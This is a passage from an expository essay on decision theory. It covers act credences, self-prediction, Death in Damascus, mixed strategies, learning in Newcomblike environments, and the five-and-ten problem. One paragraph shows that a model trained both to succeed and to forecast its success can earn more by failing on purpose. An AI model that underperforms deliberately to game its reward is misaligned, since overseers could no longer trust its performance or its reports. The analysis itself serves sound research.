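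Rabinowicz describes an arrangement that could in principle measure an act credence. Nora commits to buying or selling the concert ticket at a fixed price, whichever the other party later demands. If she has no idea which it will be, the commitment gives her no extra reason to go to the concert or stay away. If her credence in A is 0.7, she expects the ticket to pay $3.50, so she expects to lose 50 cents if she has to buy at $4 or sell at $3. If she judges the commitment by the worse of its two expected results, she will accept it only at $3.50. Rabinowicz admits that people are hardly ever this uncertain about what the other party will demand. The result also depends on the rule she uses to choose under uncertainty, and under Levi's own rule she would refuse.

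Whether Nora has an act credence therefore depends partly on what a credence is. *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price, 2019) shows that the crowding-out thesis holds if we follow Frank Ramsey, who in the 1920s defined degrees of belief by the bets a person would accept. A bet on her own current choice only adds a reward to one of the options, so it can't define a credence. James Joyce, whom the paper quotes, replies that this makes act credences hard to measure but doesn't make them incoherent. His reply seems right unless there are independent grounds for defining credences by bets.

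### Choosing without the number

Spohn also has a simpler argument. People choose the act they like best, whatever its probability, so there is no point in giving the act a probability. Nora should go to the concert because 10 is more than 9, whether her credence that she will go is 0.1 or 0.9.

The formulas for the value of an act partly support Spohn. Only the evidential formula needs P(A), and it wouldn't need it if we treated conditional credences as basic, as Ramsey did, instead of defining them as ratios. Nora doesn't have to judge how likely she is to go to the concert before she can judge how crowded the train will be if she goes.

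Levi thinks the consequences for decision theory are serious. Richard Jeffrey's original version of evidential decision theory would have to be abandoned, because it gives a probability to every proposition, including those that describe the agent's options. Levi believes the thesis also undermines causal decision theory wherever it conflicts with evidential decision theory. Game theory often assumes that all players know that all players are rational. A player who knows that she is rational can infer that she won't make certain moves, and the weak thesis rules out that inference. Rabinowicz expects less disruption, because evidential decision theory can use conditional credences without unconditional ones, and for most purposes a player needs to assume only that the *other* players are rational.

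Rabinowicz's main reply to Spohn is that a credence's being useless is no reason to give it up. Nora may have had good evidence this morning that she was 70% likely to choose the concert. Starting to deliberate doesn't undermine that evidence, so Rabinowicz sees no reason for her credence to disappear.

He also thinks that act credences can be useful. If an option looks unattractive and Nora is unlikely to choose it, she can reasonably spend less time thinking about it. In some problems, her confidence that she will do something also affects which act is best. Spohn answered, in correspondence with Rabinowicz, that these uses belong to a theory of how people deliberate, not to decision theory. That may save the claim about decision theory, but Spohn thereby concedes that a deliberating agent can have a use for act credences.

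Joyce defends act credences in a different way. Let d be Nora's decision to go to the concert, and suppose she is sure that she will go if she decides to and won't go otherwise. Then P(A | d) = 1 and P(A | not d) = 0, so

P(A) = P(d).

If she has a credence about her decision, she must have the same credence about the act. Joyce thinks she needs credences about her decision because forming them helps cause her to act. As the concert comes to look better than the film, her confidence in d rises, and she has decided when she becomes certain of d.

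This would be wishful thinking if Nora were forecasting the weather. But Joyce holds that beliefs about one's own decisions are self-fulfilling, so becoming more confident in d gives her evidence for d. He concludes that a free agent can ignore earlier evidence about what she is likely to do. Liu and Price question this with the example of a coin that has "The result is heads" written on one side and "The result is tails" on the other. Whichever sentence lands face up will be true, but people can still have evidence about the result before the toss.

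Joyce and Levi disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. Joyce agrees that Nora's credence in A is never a reason for or against A, and he too calls act credences "a kind of epiphenomena". He keeps them because they accompany beliefs that help cause her action.

### Gaps in what she believes

Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, rejects the thesis outright and argues that it leaves troublesome gaps in an agent's credences, including those about anything that depends on her choice. In one of his examples, he is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can't have a credence that he will go to Iraq, he can't have one that she will worry.

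Looser connections have the same effect. Suppose that Nora thinks she is 80% likely to be tired tomorrow (E) if she goes to the concert, and 30% likely if she goes to the film. If she also has a credence of 0.65 that she will be tired, the laws of probability determine her credence in A:

P(A) = (P(E) − P(E | B)) / (P(E | A) − P(E | B)) = (0.65 − 0.3)/(0.8 − 0.3) = 0.7.

She could avoid having a credence about the concert only by giving up her credence about being tired. Defenders of the strong thesis accept this. Rabinowicz notes that Spohn and Levi extend the thesis to every event whose probability depends on the agent's current options.

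*Heart of DARCness* (Liu and Price 2019) quotes several more of Hájek's objections to answer them. Bayesians hold that rational people change their credences only in response to evidence. On the strong thesis, Nora's credence disappears when she starts to deliberate and another appears when she finishes, and neither change is a response to evidence in the usual way. Hájek also finds it odd that her friend can have a credence about her choice when she can't, since she has all her friend's evidence and also knows her own mind.

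Liu and Price reply that gaps like this are common in anyone who takes time to think. Miss Marple was 75% confident that the butler did it, but she found new evidence at lunch and is still working out what it means. Reporting that she is still 75% confident would be misleading, and she has not yet arrived at a new figure.

The comparison makes gaps seem less strange, but it doesn't show that Nora must have one. Miss Marple has new evidence to take in, whereas Nora may have learned nothing since this morning. Liu and Price also accept that one could describe Miss Marple as keeping her old credence, marked as under review. They think much of the dispute is over choices like this about how to use the word "credence".

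They say the same about Joyce and Levi. Joyce counts an intention as partly a belief, so when Nora forms an intention to go to the concert, she is predicting that she will go. Levi reserves the word "prediction" for beliefs that rest on evidence, but he wouldn't deny that Nora can form an intention.

### Deciding and finding out

Liu and Price do think one part of the thesis is more than a matter of wording. They base that part on the philosopher Richard Moran's account of how people know their own minds. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you normally think about the weather, not yourself. If someone asks what you believed yesterday, you have to look for evidence, such as your memories. Moran calls the first way of answering deliberative and the second theoretical.

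In Liu and Price's example, the owner of a guesthouse asks whether you will have toast today and whether you expect to order toast tomorrow. You answer the first question by deciding and the second by predicting. If the owner also asks whether you *expect* to order toast today, this seems to repeat the first question. You would normally answer it by deciding, not by counting how often you have ordered toast this week.

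This is also their answer to Hájek's puzzle about why Nora should know less than her friend. Nora, unlike her friend, can find out what she will do by making the decision. While she is deciding, she isn't treating her choice as something to predict from her past behaviour.

Moran's account plausibly describes how people answer such questions, but it doesn't rule out Nora having another number available. Liu and Price imagine an agent whose phone forecasts its owner's choices. If Nora's phone shows 70%, and she knows that its forecasts are usually well calibrated, she can believe the forecast and still choose on the merits. Liu and Price would say that the phone isn't part of the agent, because it has no responsibility for the choice. Someone who counts Nora and her phone together as one agent will say that the agent has an act credence, but will agree with Liu and Price about everything that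 happens.

### Using a forecast of one's later choices

A forecast of your own choice can matter a great deal for an earlier choice, even if it is useless for the one it predicts. White, in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, agrees with Spohn and Levi that if you are deciding whether to get up, the fact that you will probably stay in bed is no reason to get up or to stay there. You can prove the prediction wrong by getting up. But suppose you are deciding whether to phone your mother on Mother's Day, and you know from experience that you will probably say something cruel. It seems sensible to consider that before you dial.

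Berislav Marušić calls this kind of prediction evasive. What you say to your mother is up to you, so you should decide to be kind instead of treating your behaviour as something that will happen to you. White replies that you can't settle the matter now, because you may abandon your resolution during the call. You can admit this and still accept that you will be responsible for what you say.

White still thinks some uses of self-prediction are evasive. Pierre has promised to keep a friend's secret, but expects to let it slip sooner or later. He reasons that he might as well tell it now, while it will get a laugh.

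An expected-value calculation can support both the decision not to phone and Pierre's decision to tell the secret. Suppose a kind phone call is worth 10, an email 4 and a cruel call −10, and a call has a 70% chance of being cruel. Phoning then has an expected value of 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 10 = −4, so the email is better. For Pierre, suppose keeping the secret for good is worth 10, telling it now for a laugh is worth 1, and letting it slip later is worth 0. If he has a 5% chance of keeping it, trying to keep it has an expected value of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, so telling it now is better.

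White solves this by restricting which benefits count in favour of the second-best option. A benefit counts only if pursuing it is compatible with doing the best thing available. Sparing your mother's feelings counts, because a kind phone call would do that too. The laugh doesn't count, because Pierre can get it only by betraying his friend. Without the laugh, telling the secret now is worth 0, which is less than 0.5, so he should try to keep it. He could be justified in telling it now if he would otherwise reveal it when it would do much more harm.

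The rule doesn't deal with every suspicious case. Patty is giving up smoking but keeps a nearly full packet, because she will probably start again and would then save $10. Saving money is compatible with giving up, so White's rule allows it to count. But keeping the cigarettes also makes her more likely to fail. White is unsure whether this requires a second rule or whether including the higher risk of failure in the calculation is enough.

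Pierre's 5% could be perfectly calibrated. If so, his mistake lies in how he uses the forecast.

Making the forecast too high is also a mistake. In *Deliberation and prediction*, Vavova borrows Marušić's example of someone who is considering running a marathon but has kept only 30% of her past exercise resolutions. A second runner is sure to keep training but has a 30% chance of getting a place in the race through a lottery. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both runners. But the first runner's training is up to her, and Vavova argues that the runner would be wrong to treat it like a lottery.

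Vavova suggests that the first runner might reasonably be more than 30% confident, although this would violate the Principal Principle. But if runners like her keep 30% of their resolutions, forecasts above 30% will be miscalibrated because they are too high on average, even though each runner was free to keep training. Vavova's more convincing point is that the runner can use the low figure to plan, as smokers do when they arrange support before they try to quit.

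### Forecasting and choosing in one machine

On the account in Schwarz's *Objects of Choice* (2020), an agent can do something, in the sense that matters for decision theory, if some possible change in its beliefs or desires would lead to a decision that brings it about. A walker at a junction can go left or right, because the direction they take depends on their beliefs and desires. Someone who has fallen out of a helicopter cannot avoid hitting the ground, because they will hit it whatever they want or believe. By this standard, a network can have options even if its designers can predict what it will do. Schwarz notes that people who apply decision theory in artificial intelligence take such predictability for granted.

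By this standard, the ticket system can answer a ticket that it is bound to pass on, as long as it would have answered if it had assessed the ticket differently. This assumes that its assessments are enough like beliefs. The system still has that option even if its designer knows the outcome. Levi's weak thesis doesn't conflict with this, because it concerns what the agent has ruled out, not what an observer knows.

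Schwarz also describes how such an agent might represent its options. A robot can send its motors a command that normally moves it left, but there is a 20% chance that a slippery floor or a glass wall will stop it. The robot therefore chooses the command rather than the movement. Schwarz gives each command a label, such as L, and the robot learns from experience what tends to happen after it chooses L. If moving left is worth 10 and staying put is worth 0, choosing L has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8. The robot can calculate this without a probability for L, as Spohn would expect. But Schwarz also allows the robot to give the labels probabilities, and it becomes certain of L when it chooses L. Under the strong thesis, the robot must not give L a probability before then.

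Whether forecasting a choice interferes with making it depends on how the agent works. Liu and Price imagine two machines that act on the result of a random toss. One contains a coin, and can give heads a probability of 50% while the coin is in the air. The other has no coin, so it unplugs its central processor and tosses that. It can't consider any evidence until the processor is back in place. Liu and Price suggest that people may be a little like the second machine if choosing takes up all their attention.

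The ticket system can keep forecasting separate from choosing, because one program can report that the probability of passing the ticket on is 0.7 while another draws the random number. A language model can also keep them separate by forecasting and choosing in different conversations. A model that has to forecast its decision halfway through its reasoning is closer to Nora, because it may produce the forecast by continuing to reason about what to do.

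Researchers don't need bets to measure a network's forecasts either, since they can use a Brier score. But this works only if the score doesn't affect the network's choice. Suppose that a system values A at 10 and B at 9, has already forecast A with a probability of 0.2, and loses five times the squared error of its forecast. Doing A is now worth 10 − 5 × 0.8² = 6.8, and doing B is worth 9 − 5 × 0.2² = 8.8. The system will do B because the penalty is smaller. The penalty has the same effect on its choice as the film ticket had on Nora's.

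The same thing could happen when developers train a single model both to succeed and to forecast its success. Suppose it earns 1 for succeeding and loses w times the squared error of its forecast. If it tries and has an even chance of success, its best forecast is 0.5 and its expected reward is 0.5 − 0.25w. If it fails on purpose and forecasts 0, it gets 0. So failing on purpose has the higher expected reward when w is greater than 2. Hathidara's training also combined the two rewards, but it didn't make the model worse at its game.

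## Death in Damascus and other choices that are predicted

Bob could defy the machine's forecast only because he saw it. A forecast can also matter to an agent that never sees it, if somebody else has already acted on it. *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (Armendt, 2019) quotes the best-known example, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper published in 1978. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then says he is coming for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, and Death finds him there the next day. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo.

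Death keeps an appointment book, which he fills in weeks ahead using highly reliable predictions of where people will be. A person dies if and only if the book names the city where that person turns out to be. Suppose a traveller in Damascus knows this and must choose between staying and going to Aleppo.

### How deliberation settles at one half

Let survival be worth 100 to the traveller and death 0, and suppose he regards Death's predictions as practically certain to be right. If his credence that he will be in Damascus tomorrow is p, his credence that Death will be there should also be p. Nothing he does now can change the book, so causal decision theory gives the two cities these values:

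U(Damascus) = 100(1 − p)

U(Aleppo) = 100p

If p is 0.9, Damascus is worth 10 and Aleppo 90. But once he leans towards Aleppo, he has evidence that the book lists Aleppo, and Damascus starts to look better. If he became certain of going to either city, that city would be worth 0 and the other 100.

The philosopher Brian Skyrms modelled deliberation of this kind as a gradual process. The agent has a credence in each act, which Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, defines as a credence about what it will choose at the end of deliberation. (Levi and Spohn would not allow the agent such a credence.) The credence rises for whichever act currently looks better, and it rises faster when the difference in value is larger. Suppose the traveller's p moves by a quarter of a percentage point for every point of difference:

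| Step | p | Value of Damascus | Value of Aleppo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.9 | 10 | 90 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 30 | 70 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 40 | 60 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 45 | 55 |

Each step halves the distance to ½. At ½ both cities are worth 50 and he has no reason to adjust further, so he has reached a deliberational equilibrium. But if p moved by a full percentage point for every point of difference, it would jump from 0.9 to 0.1 and back, forever. Armendt says that deliberation in separate steps can oscillate like this, but that it will converge if the adjustments shrink suitably over time.

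Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, argues that causal decision theory doesn't tell the traveller to leave for Aleppo at the start, even though Aleppo is then worth 90. On his account, an agent should act on its valuations only when they reflect all its available evidence about what its acts would cause. At the start, the traveller hasn't yet taken account of his own preference for Aleppo, which is evidence about where Death will be.

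An agent that follows evidential decision theory can reach a definite answer. In an example from *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan 2023), survival is worth 10 and fleeing subtracts 1. The agent starts with a credence of 0.99 that Death is in Aleppo if the agent flees there, and 0.01 if the agent stays in Damascus. As the agent learns about its own beliefs and desires, its act becomes weaker evidence of where Death is, and on one plausible version of the process both credences move to 0.5. Staying then has an expected value of 5 and fleeing 4, so the agent becomes certain that it will stay.

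### What the number describes

A traveller at the causal equilibrium still has to choose a city. Armendt says the traveller simply breaks a tie. Joyce would let him go to either city or toss a coin. According to *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017), the philosopher Frank Arntzenius thinks the theory tells the traveller only what to believe, not what to do.

Joyce also has an unusual view of the agent's credences about what it will do. They are ordinary predictions while the agent is deliberating, but at equilibrium they measure how strongly it is motivated towards each act. The agent can then believe that people with its motivations choose Damascus half the time without believing that it has a 50% chance of doing so itself.

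Soares and Levinstein want an agent's credence about its own act to be calibrated. If the agent often faces problems like this and ends up 50% confident that it will perform one act, it should perform that act about half the time. If it predictably performs the act 90% of the time, it has ignored evidence about itself.

This requirement is hard for a deterministic program to meet. In Python, for example, the standard function for finding the largest item in a list returns the first one if there is a tie. A program that used it and listed Damascus first would go to Damascus every time it reached the equilibrium, so its credence of ½ in going there would be 50 percentage points too low. If it could predict how it broke ties, it couldn't stay at the equilibrium, because it would become confident of going to Damascus and start to prefer Aleppo. A credence of ½ is therefore stable only if the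 program can't predict how it will break the tie. For the credence to be calibrated as well, the result has to vary from one occasion to the next, perhaps with a pseudo-random draw.

Joyce's main example shows how far an equilibrium credence can be from a frequency. You are deciding whether to shoot a king. Killing him is worth 10, missing him is worth −10, and not shooting is worth 0. In your population, 30% of people have a brain lesion that would make them miss, and anyone without it who shoots will hit. 70% of people with the lesion shoot, compared with 10% of people without it. Shooting is worth 10 − 20P(lesion), so you are in equilibrium only when your credence that you have the lesion is ½.

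Your credence that you will shoot depends on what else you hold fixed. If you hold fixed the shooting rates for people with and without the lesion, your credence is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 40%. If you hold fixed your views about how strongly shooting or not shooting would indicate the lesion, it is 60%. Joyce prefers 40% but admits he has no principled argument against 60%.

Neither figure matches the population, in which 30% of people have the lesion and 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 28% shoot. If everyone deliberated as Joyce recommends, they would all be 50% confident that they have the lesion and 40% confident that they will shoot. Joyce can say that the 40% is no longer a straight prediction, but then it is hard to see why someone in equilibrium should believe that 40% of people with the same motivations shoot.

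In the Damascus case, the traveller's credence of ½ in each city might well be calibrated, but he also values each city as if it gave him a 50% chance of survival. *Death in Damascus*, a page on the forum LessWrong, describes an offer to sell him a $1 ticket that pays $11 if he survives. If the offer is part of the choice between the cities, the ticket adds 0.5 × 11 − 1 = $4.50 to the value of either one, so he buys it. Yet if Death is always right, the ticket never pays. The traveller should be nearly certain that he and Death will be in the same city. He overvalues the ticket because the causal formula holds Death's location fixed while comparing the two cities.

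### A coin that Death cannot predict

In 2014 the philosopher Arif Ahmed added a third option. For a small fee, the traveller can choose his destination by tossing a coin. Death can predict whether he will pay, but not how the coin will land. As *Dicing with death* explains, tossing the coin cuts his chance of dying from about 1 to ½, but causal decision theory seems to imply that he shouldn't pay to do it.

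Suppose that the fee is 1. On the causal formula, using the coin is worth

½ × 100(1 − p) + ½ × 100p − 1 = 49,

whatever p is. The values of the two cities always add up to 100, so at least one of them is worth 50 or more. The traveller therefore never buys the coin, although people who buy it end up with 49 on average and people who don't end up with 0.

Soares and Levinstein doubt that even committed defenders of causal decision theory would refuse the coin. They propose functional decision theory, in which an agent asks what would happen if its decision procedure gave a different output. Death predicts the traveller by running something like a copy of that procedure, so a different output would also have changed the appointment book. Choosing either city is then worth 0 and the coin is worth 49. But the theory needs an account of what would be true if a mathematical function had a different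 output, and Soares and Levinstein concede that nobody has a full one. Solomon, in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, describes the right causal response to such unstable choices as an open problem.

The coin helps only if Death cannot predict it. In a later version of *Cheating Death in Damascus*, the traveller can toss a "mental coin" that seems patternless to him but that Death can predict. He goes to each city about half the time and dies every time. A network that samples its actions with a pseudo-random generator is in the same position if the predictor has its seed. If the predictor has only the program, the network can still escape half the time. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) treats this as the more realistic case for AI, because others may know an AI's source code, and so the distribution of its actions,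 without being able to predict each one.

### Who is uncertain in a mixed strategy?

Game theorists study similar choices in games between two ordinary players. In matching pennies, each player shows one side of a coin, heads or tails. One player, the matcher, wins $1 from the other if the coins match and loses $1 if they differ. A player whose choice is predictable can expect to lose. The game has one Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only their own. In this equilibrium, each player shows heads with probability ½. This is a mixed strategy, meaning one that gives positive probability to more than one action.

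The obvious interpretation is that each player makes a random draw. A deterministic agent can do this if it has access to a coin. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, points out that "flip a coin" can be the fixed output of a deterministic decision procedure. But a player whose opponent shows heads half the time will break even on average whether it plays heads, plays tails or flips a coin. The only reason to flip is to guard against an opponent who could otherwise predict the player's choice.

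In 1987 Robert Aumann suggested instead that the ½ is the *other* player's credence about what the matcher will do. The matcher may have a definite reason for showing heads and need not flip a coin. Joyce explains that in such an equilibrium each player knows no more about the other's act than if a random process with those probabilities had produced it. Joyce models his account of act credences on Aumann's, although the example of the king has no second player to be uncertain.

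But why should the other player's credence be ½ rather than some other number? John Harsanyi gave an answer in 1973, now known as purification. Suppose each player gets a small bonus for showing heads, anywhere from 0 to 10 cents with equal probability, and knows only their own bonus. Let p be the probability that the matcher shows heads, as seen by someone who doesn't know the matcher's bonus, and let q be the same for the other player. With a bonus of a dollars, the matcher expects 2q − 1 + a from heads and 1 − 2q from tails, so heads is better when

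a > 2 − 4q.

The other player wants the coins to differ. With a bonus of b dollars, that player does better with heads when

b > 4p − 2.

Since the bonuses are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1,

p = 1 − (2 − 4q)/0.1 and q = 1 − (4p − 2)/0.1.

The solution is p ≈ 0.513 and q ≈ 0.488. The matcher shows heads when their bonus is above about 4.9 cents, and the other player shows heads when theirs is above about 5.1 cents. Neither chooses at random, and each strictly prefers their choice unless their bonus is exactly at the cutoff. But an opponent who can't see the bonus should be close to 50% confident of heads. If the bonuses only go up to 1 cent, the probabilities are 0.501 and 0.499. Harsanyi proved that, in almost all games with finitely many actions, players with small private differences in payoff can approximate any mixed equilibrium in this way.

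The bonus in this example always favours heads, but the probabilities are still near ½. If the matcher showed heads much more often than that, the other player would switch to tails, and the matcher would then do better with tails too. In Harsanyi's game, the players' responses to each other make the probability of heads insensitive to the distribution of bonuses, just as the alternating pockets on the roulette wheel made the probability of black insensitive to the distribution of speeds.

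Harsanyi's players are deterministic in the same way as a greedy network, because each player's bonus fixes their action. A forecaster who can't see the bonuses is calibrated at about 50%, and one who can see them is right every time. Death could easily beat these players, and could beat Aumann's too if he knew their reasons. An opponent can't reliably predict a player who decides by tossing a private coin, even if the opponent knows everything about them except how the coin will land.

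### When a short seed is enough

Playing matching pennies many times with a fair coin requires one random bit per round. A computer might instead use a pseudo-random generator to produce the bits from a short random seed. Whether this is safe depends on how much its opponent can compute.

Suppose the seed has k bits and the opponent knows the program and has unlimited computing power. Each round, the opponent checks what the program would do with every seed consistent with the program's past actions, and bets on the more common action. Every wrong bet rules out at least half the remaining seeds, so the opponent is wrong at most k times, and at most k/2 times on average. With a 64-bit seed, the opponent would lose at most 32 of 1,000 rounds on average and so expect to win at least $936 overall.

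Michele Budinich and Lance Fortnow worked out how much randomness the repeated game needs in *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness* (2011). They call a pair of strategies an approximate equilibrium if neither player could gain more than a small amount e per round by switching. When the players have unlimited computing power, an approximate equilibrium over n rounds requires each of them to have at least (1 − e)n random bits, which is 900 bits for e = 0.1 and 1,000 rounds.

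Players need far fewer random bits if their running time can grow no faster than a fixed power of n and one-way functions exist. The number of bits can then grow as slowly as the square root of n, or any other positive power of n. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and cryptographers know how to build good pseudo-random generators from them. Budinich and Fortnow also proved that if one-way functions don't exist, a player with so few random bits can't stay unpredictable even to opponents with limited computing power.

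Pavel Hubáček, Moni Naor and Jonathan Ullman extended these results in 2015 to a large class of games, including two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss and every equilibrium requires randomness. They also found games that require randomness for an equilibrium when played once, but need only a fixed number of random bits however many rounds are played. So the need for fresh randomness in every round comes from the direct conflict between the players, not from repetition alone.

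The guarantee for short seeds requires a cryptographic generator and a secret seed. The Mersenne Twister wouldn't work, because an opponent who sees one bit of its output per round could win every round after roughly the first 20,000.

### Randomising with no opponent

Randomising can also help when nobody is trying to predict the agent. In a 1997 example from Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein, an absent-minded driver has to take the second exit from a motorway to get home. The exits look the same, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other. Leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and missing both is worth 1.

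If he continues at each exit with probability p, his expected payoff is

p(1 − p) × 4 + p² × 1 = 4p − 3p².

The expected payoff is highest at p = 2/3, where it is 4/3. A driver who always leaves gets 0, and one who always continues gets 1. A fixed rule does badly because it makes him do the same thing at both exits, and he gets home only if he continues at the first and leaves at the second. A greedy network that receives the same image at both exits has the same problem.

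The draws have to be independent, but they don't have to be secret. If the driver's generator restarts from the same seed at each exit, he gets the same draw both times. He then continues twice with probability p and otherwise leaves at the first exit, so his expected payoff is only p. A generator that continues from its last state avoids this, but its state then records whether he has passed an exit. If he could read that state, he would continue at the first exit, leave at the second, and get 4 every time.

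Piccione and Rubinstein worried that the driver would want to change his plan on reaching an exit. He always reaches the first exit and reaches the second on two trips out of three, so 60% of his arrivals at an exit are at the first. If he is 60% confident that this is the first exit, it seems that he should reconsider. Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry replied that he controls only what he does at the present exit. If he leaves now, he can expect 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. If he continues now and sticks to his plan at any later exit, he can expect

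0.6 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6.

The two are equal, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. The traveller in Damascus was also indifferent between his options at the equilibrium. But the driver's draws raise his average payoff, while the traveller's credence of ½ doesn't make him more likely to survive.

Randomising would be pointless if the driver could tell the exits apart. In a Markov decision process, the standard model of a fully observed environment, the agent sees the current state, and only this state and its action affect what happens next. Bell and colleagues note that every such process has a deterministic optimal policy. If one action in a state is worth 5 in the long run and another is worth 3, no mixture of them is worth more than 5. The agent doesn't need to see the whole state if it has a good memory. *Asymptotic Learnability of Reinforcement Problems with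 Arbitrary Dependence* makes the same point about policies that can use the complete history of what the agent has observed and done. (An agent that is still learning may need to randomise for other reasons, such as exploration.)

### Learning when others react to the policy

This result about deterministic policies assumes that the environment responds only to the agent's actions, not to the probabilities with which it chooses them. Bell and colleagues studied learning when that assumption fails. In one of their examples, a self-driving car can drive cautiously or more aggressively. If it picked a style at random each day, other drivers would treat it the same either way, and caution would probably look worthwhile. But if other drivers learn that cars of this type are *always* cautious, they may start cutting in front of them. Journeys then take longer, and caution improves safety less.

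In one version of Death in Damascus, Death picks a city at random, with the same probabilities as the agent's policy but independently of the agent's actual choice. Escaping is worth 10 and dying 0, so an agent that goes to Damascus with probability p gets 20p(1 − p) on average. This average is 5 at p = ½ and 0 if the agent always goes to the same city.

Bell and colleagues consider agents that estimate the value of each action from past rewards and increasingly favour the one with the highest estimate. They prove that if such an agent explores enough and its policy converges, the policy must be ratifiable: every action the agent still takes must be at least as good as any alternative, given that policy. In the Damascus problem, the only such policy is p = ½.

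Some agents can never settle there. A common learning method takes the action with the highest estimated value except on a small share of rounds, when it explores. If it explores on 1% of rounds, the agent goes to its favoured city 99% of the time, usually meets Death there, lowers its estimate and eventually switches to the other city. It might visit the two cities equally often in the long run, so a forecaster who knew only the long-run totals could be calibrated at 50%. But Death responds to the agent's current policy, so the agent would earn only 20 × 0.99 × 0.01 ≈ 0.2 per round instead of 5.

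Agents that apply the softmax formula to their estimates can do better. Bell and colleagues tested them on a version where dying in Aleppo is worth 5. The best policy there is to go to Aleppo with probability 2/3, and the agents reliably learned it if the temperature fell slowly enough. For the formula to give Aleppo twice the probability of Damascus, Aleppo's estimate must be higher by about 0.69 times the temperature. As the temperature approaches zero, the two-to-one odds depend on an ever smaller difference between the estimates. Harsanyi's players similarly acted on bonuses of a few cents.

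Even with slow cooling, these agents don't always settle on a policy. Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three actions and proved that the agents almost never settle in it. They suspect the same is true of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that copies the agent's probabilities, when the penalty for losing is ten times the reward for winning. In their simulations, agents kept changing which action they favoured.

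Even an agent whose policy converges may converge on a bad one. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts a large prize in a closed box only if it expects the agent to take that box and leave a smaller prize that is in plain view. In the version that Bell and colleagues use, the large prize is 10, the small one is 5, and the predictor fills the box with the same probability that the agent's policy gives to leaving the small prize. Always leaving the small prize earns 10, and always taking both earns 5. But under any given policy, taking both is worth 5 more than taking the closed box alone, so taking both is the only ratifiable policy. The agent learns this difference in value and ends up taking both.

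One remedy is to estimate the value of whole policies instead of single actions. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites the results of Bell and colleagues as a reason for this approach. It describes an agent that considers several hypotheses about its environment, including some in which rewards depend on its policy, and picks the policy whose worst-case expected reward across them is highest. Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021), in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, go further by letting the environment simulate the agent, so that rewards can depend on what it *would* do in situations it never meets. They argue that an agent can do well across many such environments only if it takes its own hypothetical behaviour into account.

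## An agent certain of what it will do

Death's predictions were a problem for the traveller because Death acted on them. An agent that knows itself well can have a similar problem even when nobody else is predicting it.

### Five dollars or ten

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with the five-and-ten problem. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money, so it should take the $10. But suppose it has studied its own program and is certain that it will take the $5. It then assigns probability 0 to taking the $10, so the evidential formula for the expected value of that action divides zero by zero. The result is undefined, and the agent can't compare it with the value of taking the $5. Any coherent agent that knows its own code and inputs will be this certain of its action.

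People don't seem to have this problem. If you know that you will take the $10, you may believe something absurd about the case where you take the $5, such as that you must have gone blind. That belief does no harm, because you take the $10 anyway. Demski and Garrabrant worry about an agent that takes the $5, knows that it will, and has absurd beliefs about what would happen if it took the $10.

### Misled by a proof

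An agent can also go wrong without using probabilities. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that has access to its own code and the code of a tiny universe, which pays the program the value of whichever bill it takes. The program searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take $5 I get x, and if I take $10 I get y". It takes the $5 if it finds a proof where x is greater than y, and the $10 if it runs out of time first.

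It seems that no such proof could exist. But let X be the statement "if the agent takes $5 it gets $5, and if it takes $10 it gets $0", and consider this argument:

1. Suppose that X has a proof and that the agent has time to find it.
2. The agent finds the proof, sees that 5 is more than 0, and takes the $5.
3. X is then true. The first half is true because the agent takes $5 and gets $5. The second half is true because logic counts "if A then B" as true whenever A is false, and the agent does not take $10.
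4. So if X has a proof, X is true. The agent can prove this much by reading its own code.
5. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, any system that can prove "if X has a proof, then X is true" can also prove X.
6. The agent therefore finds a proof of X and takes the $5.

The proof is valid and X is true, but the second half of X is true only because the agent doesn't take the $10. The mistake is to treat X as a guide to what would happen if the agent did take it. Thinking for longer makes things worse, because the agent can make this mistake only if it has enough time to find the proof.

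This program is slightly rigged, since it takes the $10 only by default. A fairer version looks for the shortest proof about both payoffs and takes whichever bill pays more according to that proof. It takes the $10 in this simple universe, where the honest proof is very short. But if someone rewrites the universe in complicated code with the same payoffs, the misleading proof can be shorter, because the honest proof has to work through all that code and the misleading one doesn't.

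Anyone reading the two programs can see that the $10 is better. A commenter on the forum post *On decision-prediction fixed points* similarly points out that you can know exactly which move a chess program will make and still ask what would happen if it made another. We can do this because we treat the rest of the world as a function of the program's output, and can put in any output. Demski and Garrabrant reply that an agent inside the world sees only what follows from the one action it takes, and never observes that function.

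### A tiny chance of taking the $10

No real machine can be completely certain of its own actions, because hardware sometimes fails. Taking the $10 would then have a small positive probability, so its value would be defined. But *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) points out that the value can still be badly wrong. In its example, an agent almost always takes the worse of two actions, and takes the better one only if cosmic rays damage its circuits. When the agent considers the better action, it therefore assumes that it has been damaged and needs an expensive repair.

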